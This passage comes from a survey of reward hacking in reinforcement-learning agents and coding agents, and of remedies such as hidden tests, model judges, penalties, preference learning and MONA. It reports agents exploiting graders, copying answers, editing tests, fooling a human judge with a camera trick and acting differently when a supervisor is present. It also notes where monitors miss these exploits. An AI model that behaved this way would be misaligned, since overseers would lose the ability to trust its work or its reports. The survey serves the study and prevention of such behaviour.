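In another gridworld, the agent can see whether a supervisor is present, as one is in half the episodes. A shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, where the agent loses 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The agent therefore earns more reward by taking the long route under supervision and the shortcut at other times, but the hidden measure subtracts 30 points whenever it crosses the cell. If the agent could not see the supervisor, it would lose an average of 15 points by taking the shortcut, more than it would gain by saving a few steps, so Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections.

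### How well detection works

Most measurements of detection come from language-model agents that write programs. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three automatic detectors with human review. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a set of tests and the script that ran them. The agents could edit everything in the folder, so they could copy the expected answers into their programs or change the tests.

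The detectors looked for different evidence:

- Hidden tests: the researchers kept back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.
- File checks: they flagged any agent that edited or deleted the tests or the script.
- A language-model judge: another model read the problem and the final program and decided whether the solution was legitimate.

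Hidden tests were an imperfect check. They flagged 14 programs by OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Seven were reward hacks, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three relied on rules of thumb, such as always answering 0 for large inputs, which Gabor and colleagues considered undesirable but not quite hacking. Three more rule-of-thumb solutions from Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the problem poorly.

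The file checks found one agent that had edited the script before its last test run, but its program was correct anyway. They also flagged five cases in which Gemini deleted the tests after passing them, which was careless but gave it no advantage.

Of the detectors tested, the model judges did best. Among 308 programs written by Codex and Claude Code, human reviewers confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking. GPT-5, acting as the judge, missed two of them and raised three false alarms. Both misses were on problems whose tests contained a wrong answer. The judge did not see the tests, so a program written to match the wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. Twelve cases are too few to rank the better judges. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the programs that no detector had flagged, so they may have missed some hacking.

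Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5, which found hacking in 18 of 789 runs, with a false-alarm rate of 4.6% and a miss rate of 16.7%. If those rates applied to all 789 runs, the detector would find 15 of the 18 hacks and also flag about 35 honest runs. About seven in ten alarms would be false, so someone would still have to read the flagged runs.

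Thaman looked for exploits in the agent's log instead of its finished work. The software recorded every command and every file the agent read or changed, then applied fixed rules to the record. For example, reading the grader's private files counted as an exploit even if the final answer was correct. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used them. He found no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs, but a sample of that size can't rule out that up to about 6% of unflagged runs contained one, which is close to the benchmark's average exploit rate of 6.5%.

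Reading the agent's written reasoning helps too, but it is not enough by itself. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the remaining 28%.

Thaman's results also suggest where to look for exploits. He joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and exploits became much more common at the fifth. In all four types of task, this was the first step the agent could not check for itself, because the grader used hidden data. He suspects that agents take shortcuts when they can't tell whether honest work will pass.

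### Changing the reward or closing the gap

Once the designer knows how an exploit works, the most direct repair is to stop rewarding it. In the lagoon race, the bonuses could disappear for good after the boat has collected them. With γ = 0.99 and B = 300, finishing at once is worth 40, and doing one lap first is worth 0.74 × (30 + 40), or about 52. The best strategy is therefore to do one lap and then finish, because no bonuses remain. The state must now include whether the bonuses are gone. If the network's input omits this, the input at the exit is the same on the first lap as on the second, and the boat may keep lapping for no reward.

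Other repairs of this kind include potential-based shaping, which takes points back when the agent loses progress, and a higher threshold for novelty bonuses.

Thaman measured how much closing gaps in the software reduces exploits. He checked each step of the work, made the grader reject badly formed output, protected the grading files, randomised some intermediate results and limited which files agents could read. Together, these changes cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter grading with protected files cut exploits by 41.5% on its own, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%. In the log-searching task where o3 had copied the answers from a file, it did the work honestly once it could no longer read that file.

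That is a large gain for simple measures, and it answers a common worry that stricter conditions make agents less useful. But the same rules were used to count exploits before and after the change, so an agent that switched to a subtler trick could have gone unnoticed. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models improve. Results from games also call for caution. The hide-and-seek agents went from running away to surfing on boxes, and new attackers still beat KataGo after its developers had defended it against the old ones.

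### Penalties for known exploits

If the designer can detect an exploit but not remove it, a *constraint* can limit how often the agent uses it. The designer defines a penalty that grows with each use, then either forbids the agent from exceeding a total penalty or subtracts the penalty from the reward.

Osei took the second approach with the cleaning robot. The cost went up by 1 whenever the robot covered dirt, and by 1 if the game ended while it was still holding dirt it had not delivered. During training, the robot received

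change in sensor score + shaping reward − 2 × cost

Without the shaping reward, covering a patch now earns 1 − 2 = −1, while picking up a patch and delivering it earns 1. The robot never received the true reward.

The cost also measures the fault exactly. Every patch that disappears from the sensor is either covered, delivered or still in the robot's grip, and the robot can hold only one at a time. So for any episode,

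gain in sensor score = patches delivered + total cost

If the designer stopped the robot from exceeding a total cost of K, the number of deliveries would be at least the sensor gain minus K. Osei proved this but did not train a robot with a fixed limit.

The robot with the penalty covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches, whereas the earlier robot covered two and delivered none. Both reached a sensor score of 23. The robot with the penalty must have ended the game holding a patch, because its total cost was 1 even though it covered nothing. This contradicts Osei's claim that the new policy never abandons dirt.

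It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 recorded games of an honest program. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the robot without a penalty. This suggests the recordings were essential. Testing each change separately would settle the question, preferably on more than the one room layout used here.

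The larger limitation is that Osei wrote the penalty for exploits that were already known. *Correlated Proxies* objects that constraints only move the difficulty from specifying the right reward to specifying the right constraints. This is generally fair, but listing a few forbidden acts is sometimes much easier than writing a complete reward. The rug is a good example, since the robot has no legitimate use for it.

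### Demonstrations

A designer who can't write down the task may still be able to demonstrate it. The simplest method, which OpenAI suggested for CoastRunners, trains the agent to copy a person's moves. The agent needs no score, but it can't be expected to play better than the people it copies. Small errors also add up. If a race takes 200 moves and the agent copies each one correctly 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time. A mistake may also put the boat in a position that no demonstration covered.

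Another method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains the agent on it. In principle, the agent can then surpass its teachers. The basic difficulty, as Singha (2026) notes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, is that many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. Recordings of boats that go straight to the finish line fit a reward for finishing, but they also fit a reward for staying out of the lagoon. A boat trained to stay out of the lagoon could stop halfway down the course and stay there.

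Designers can also add demonstrations to an agent's own experience while it still learns from the score. A boat that has never reached the line can then learn that B exists, but this does not repair a faulty score. If B is 300, the boat continues to lap. The recordings could help Osei's robot because the penalty had already made honest cleaning score better, and the robot only needed to discover it.

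Some tasks are too difficult for anyone to demonstrate. For example, a person can't easily show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but can recognise a good one.

### Learning the reward from people's preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to recognise good play. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

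1. The agent plays, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more reward from a *reward model*, a network that estimates how good each moment of play is.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's play, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. The program trains the reward model to agree with all the choices so far.

If the model gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

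e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the rewards in two clips total 3 and 1, the predicted chance that the person will choose the first clip is 88%. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. The program trains several reward models and mostly shows the person pairs on which the models' predictions differ, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

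The researchers tested the method on seven Atari games in which the agent never received the score. People made about 5,500 comparisons per game, each taking three to five seconds. The agents improved substantially in most games. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent beat one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, long before the game would have rewarded it. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

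The method can also teach a task that earns no points in the game. After about 1,300 comparisons, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with the other cars instead of overtaking them. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

In the lagoon race, a person could mark a clip of a boat heading for the finish line as better than a clip of one circling. OpenAI thought that even a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the CoastRunners agent out of the lagoon. The clips would need to be long enough to show the difference, because two seconds of turning could be the start of a lap of the lagoon or an ordinary bend in the course.

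A learned reward is still a proxy, so the agent can exploit errors in it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons of clips at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies of the same repeated shots. The early clips had not covered this kind of play. Asking for new comparisons throughout training gives people a chance to correct it.

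New comparisons don't help if the person is fooled too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object. The hand placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The reward model had correctly learned the person's mistaken judgement. A second camera would probably have exposed this trick.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a later extension by Ibarz and others, which combines comparisons with demonstrations. The agent first learns from human play, and the program then treats every human clip as better than every clip of the agent. This is an easy way to get comparisons while the agent is weak, but the assumption becomes false once the agent plays better than the demonstrators.

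Singha proposes giving a reward less weight when it is uncertain, either because value estimates disagree or because human judges do. In her tests, which used simulated judges, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where the estimates or judges disagree. That assumption could fail for the robot hand, since judges looking through the same camera could all agree that it had grasped the object when it had not.

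### Staying close to a trusted policy

Many exploits involve behaviour that is rare in ordinary play. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as cars drive roughly as people do. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a repair based on this observation. The agent maximises the proxy but is penalised for departing from the base policy, here ordinary human driving.

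The penalty depends on how the two policies divide their time among states and moves. If the agent spends a share p of its time on some combination of state and move, and the base policy spends a share q, the distance between them is

χ² = Σ p²/q − 1

The researchers proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the increase in average reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The number r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. If the expression in brackets is above 0, the true reward must have improved.

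Suppose r is 0.8 and cars under the base policy stand still on the slip road 2% of the time. A policy that raises this to 4%, and otherwise drives the same way, has a χ² of 0.02, so the proxy needs to rise by only 0.09 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. A policy that always stands still departs much further from the base policy, with a χ² of 49, so the proxy would have to rise by 4.2 standard deviations.

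Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the moves that two policies would choose in the same state. That can miss an exploit in a long game. In the lagoon race, a boat that differs from a human player only in its choice at the exit never leaves the lagoon, even though nearly all its moves match. The table gives the true reward under each penalty in four of the test environments (higher is better).

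| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with penalty on moves | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy with penalty on time spent | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the base policy everywhere. With a penalty on time spent, it always did better. In the blood-sugar task, where a slightly lower dose of insulin at every step adds up to a dangerous difference, this penalty recovered 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. The penalty on moves recovered nothing there. In the pandemic task, even the better penalty recovered only about a tenth. (In tomato watering, the agent trained on the true reward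 had evidently not found the best play.)

These figures are for the best-performing of several penalty strengths the researchers tried, which they could identify because they could measure the true reward. A designer who can't measure it has to estimate r, and an estimate that is too high makes the penalty too weak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and makes the same assumption about the correlation.

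The repair also needs a base policy worth staying close to. It suits a traffic program that should improve a little on human driving, but is much less suitable for AlphaZero, because the designers wanted play that no human had shown them. If the base policy already uses an exploit often, the penalty does little to discourage it. Stopping training early also limits how far a policy can drift, but doesn't control the direction of the drift.

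### Approving one step at a time

The lap in the lagoon is a plan. For 29 steps the boat earns nothing, and it takes those steps only because training passes credit back from the bonuses at the end. *MONA* (2025) removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and for each step the agent receives

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the agent's prospects. Training maximises this sum for the current step alone, as if γ were 0. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer recognises each step as good.

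In an earlier example, a designer gave the boat 30 points for every step towards the finish, and the best policy was to move back and forth just before the line. If those 30 points are given as approval under MONA, the boat stops doing this. A step back earns nothing immediately, and the boat gives no weight to the 30 points it could collect by stepping forward again. At the exit, a step towards the line earns 30 and the first step of a lap earns 0, so the boat goes to the line, reaching it in 200 steps.

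The method does not prevent exploits that earn points immediately. If a bonus worth 50 points appeared beside the exit, the boat would take it every time. *MONA* presents this as a deliberate trade-off: the designer accepts single-step reward hacking because it is easier to deal with than hacking that unfolds over many steps. That seems right for games, since a designer can find a single-step exploit by checking how many points each move earns, but would have to follow a whole sequence of moves to find a multi-step one. The method also gives the agent no incentive to learn a strategy the overseer can't follow, because it would get no extra approval.

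Training an agent on an overseer's approval can make it lose good strategies along with bad ones. David Silver recalls, in an account quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that some Go players thought AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol was a mistake by the person placing the stones. An overseer who followed the conventions of the game would not have approved the move, so a program trained on that approval would probably not have learned to play it. The loss is greatest where the designer wants the agent to outplay its overseers. *MONA* lets the designer adjust how much of the agent's foresight comes from approval and how much from ordinary optimisation, but each step towards ordinary optimisation brings back some of the risk.

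### Matching repairs to exploits

| Kind of exploit | Example | Repairs that address it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the same points repeatedly | Laps in the lagoon | Pay once; take points back for lost progress; approve each step | The designer must notice the loop or judge steps well |
| Ending or stalling the game | Jumping into the pit; pausing Tetris | Recalculate what each ending pays; remove the pause button | An unlisted way out remains available |
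| Using a malfunction | Blinking platforms in Q\*bert | Correct the game; stay close to a trusted policy | The cause may be unknown; new strategies become harder to learn |
| Deceiving an automatic check | Dirt under the rug; the hallucinated Oracle | Check something the agent can't alter; penalise the act | A penalty covers only known tricks |
| Reading or changing the grader's files | o3 copying the answers | Restrict file access; protect the grader | Subtler exploits may escape the detector |
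| Ignoring a goal the score leaves out | Finishing in CoastRunners | Imitate people; learn from their preferences | Play may stay at human level; the reward model can be wrong |
| Deceiving a human judge | The robot hand in front of the camera | Give the judge another view; add an independent measure | Agreement between judges doesn't prove them right |
| Missing better play, which can look like an exploit | Lapping when B is 1,000 | Demonstrations; potential-based shaping | Neither helps if the score itself favours lapping |
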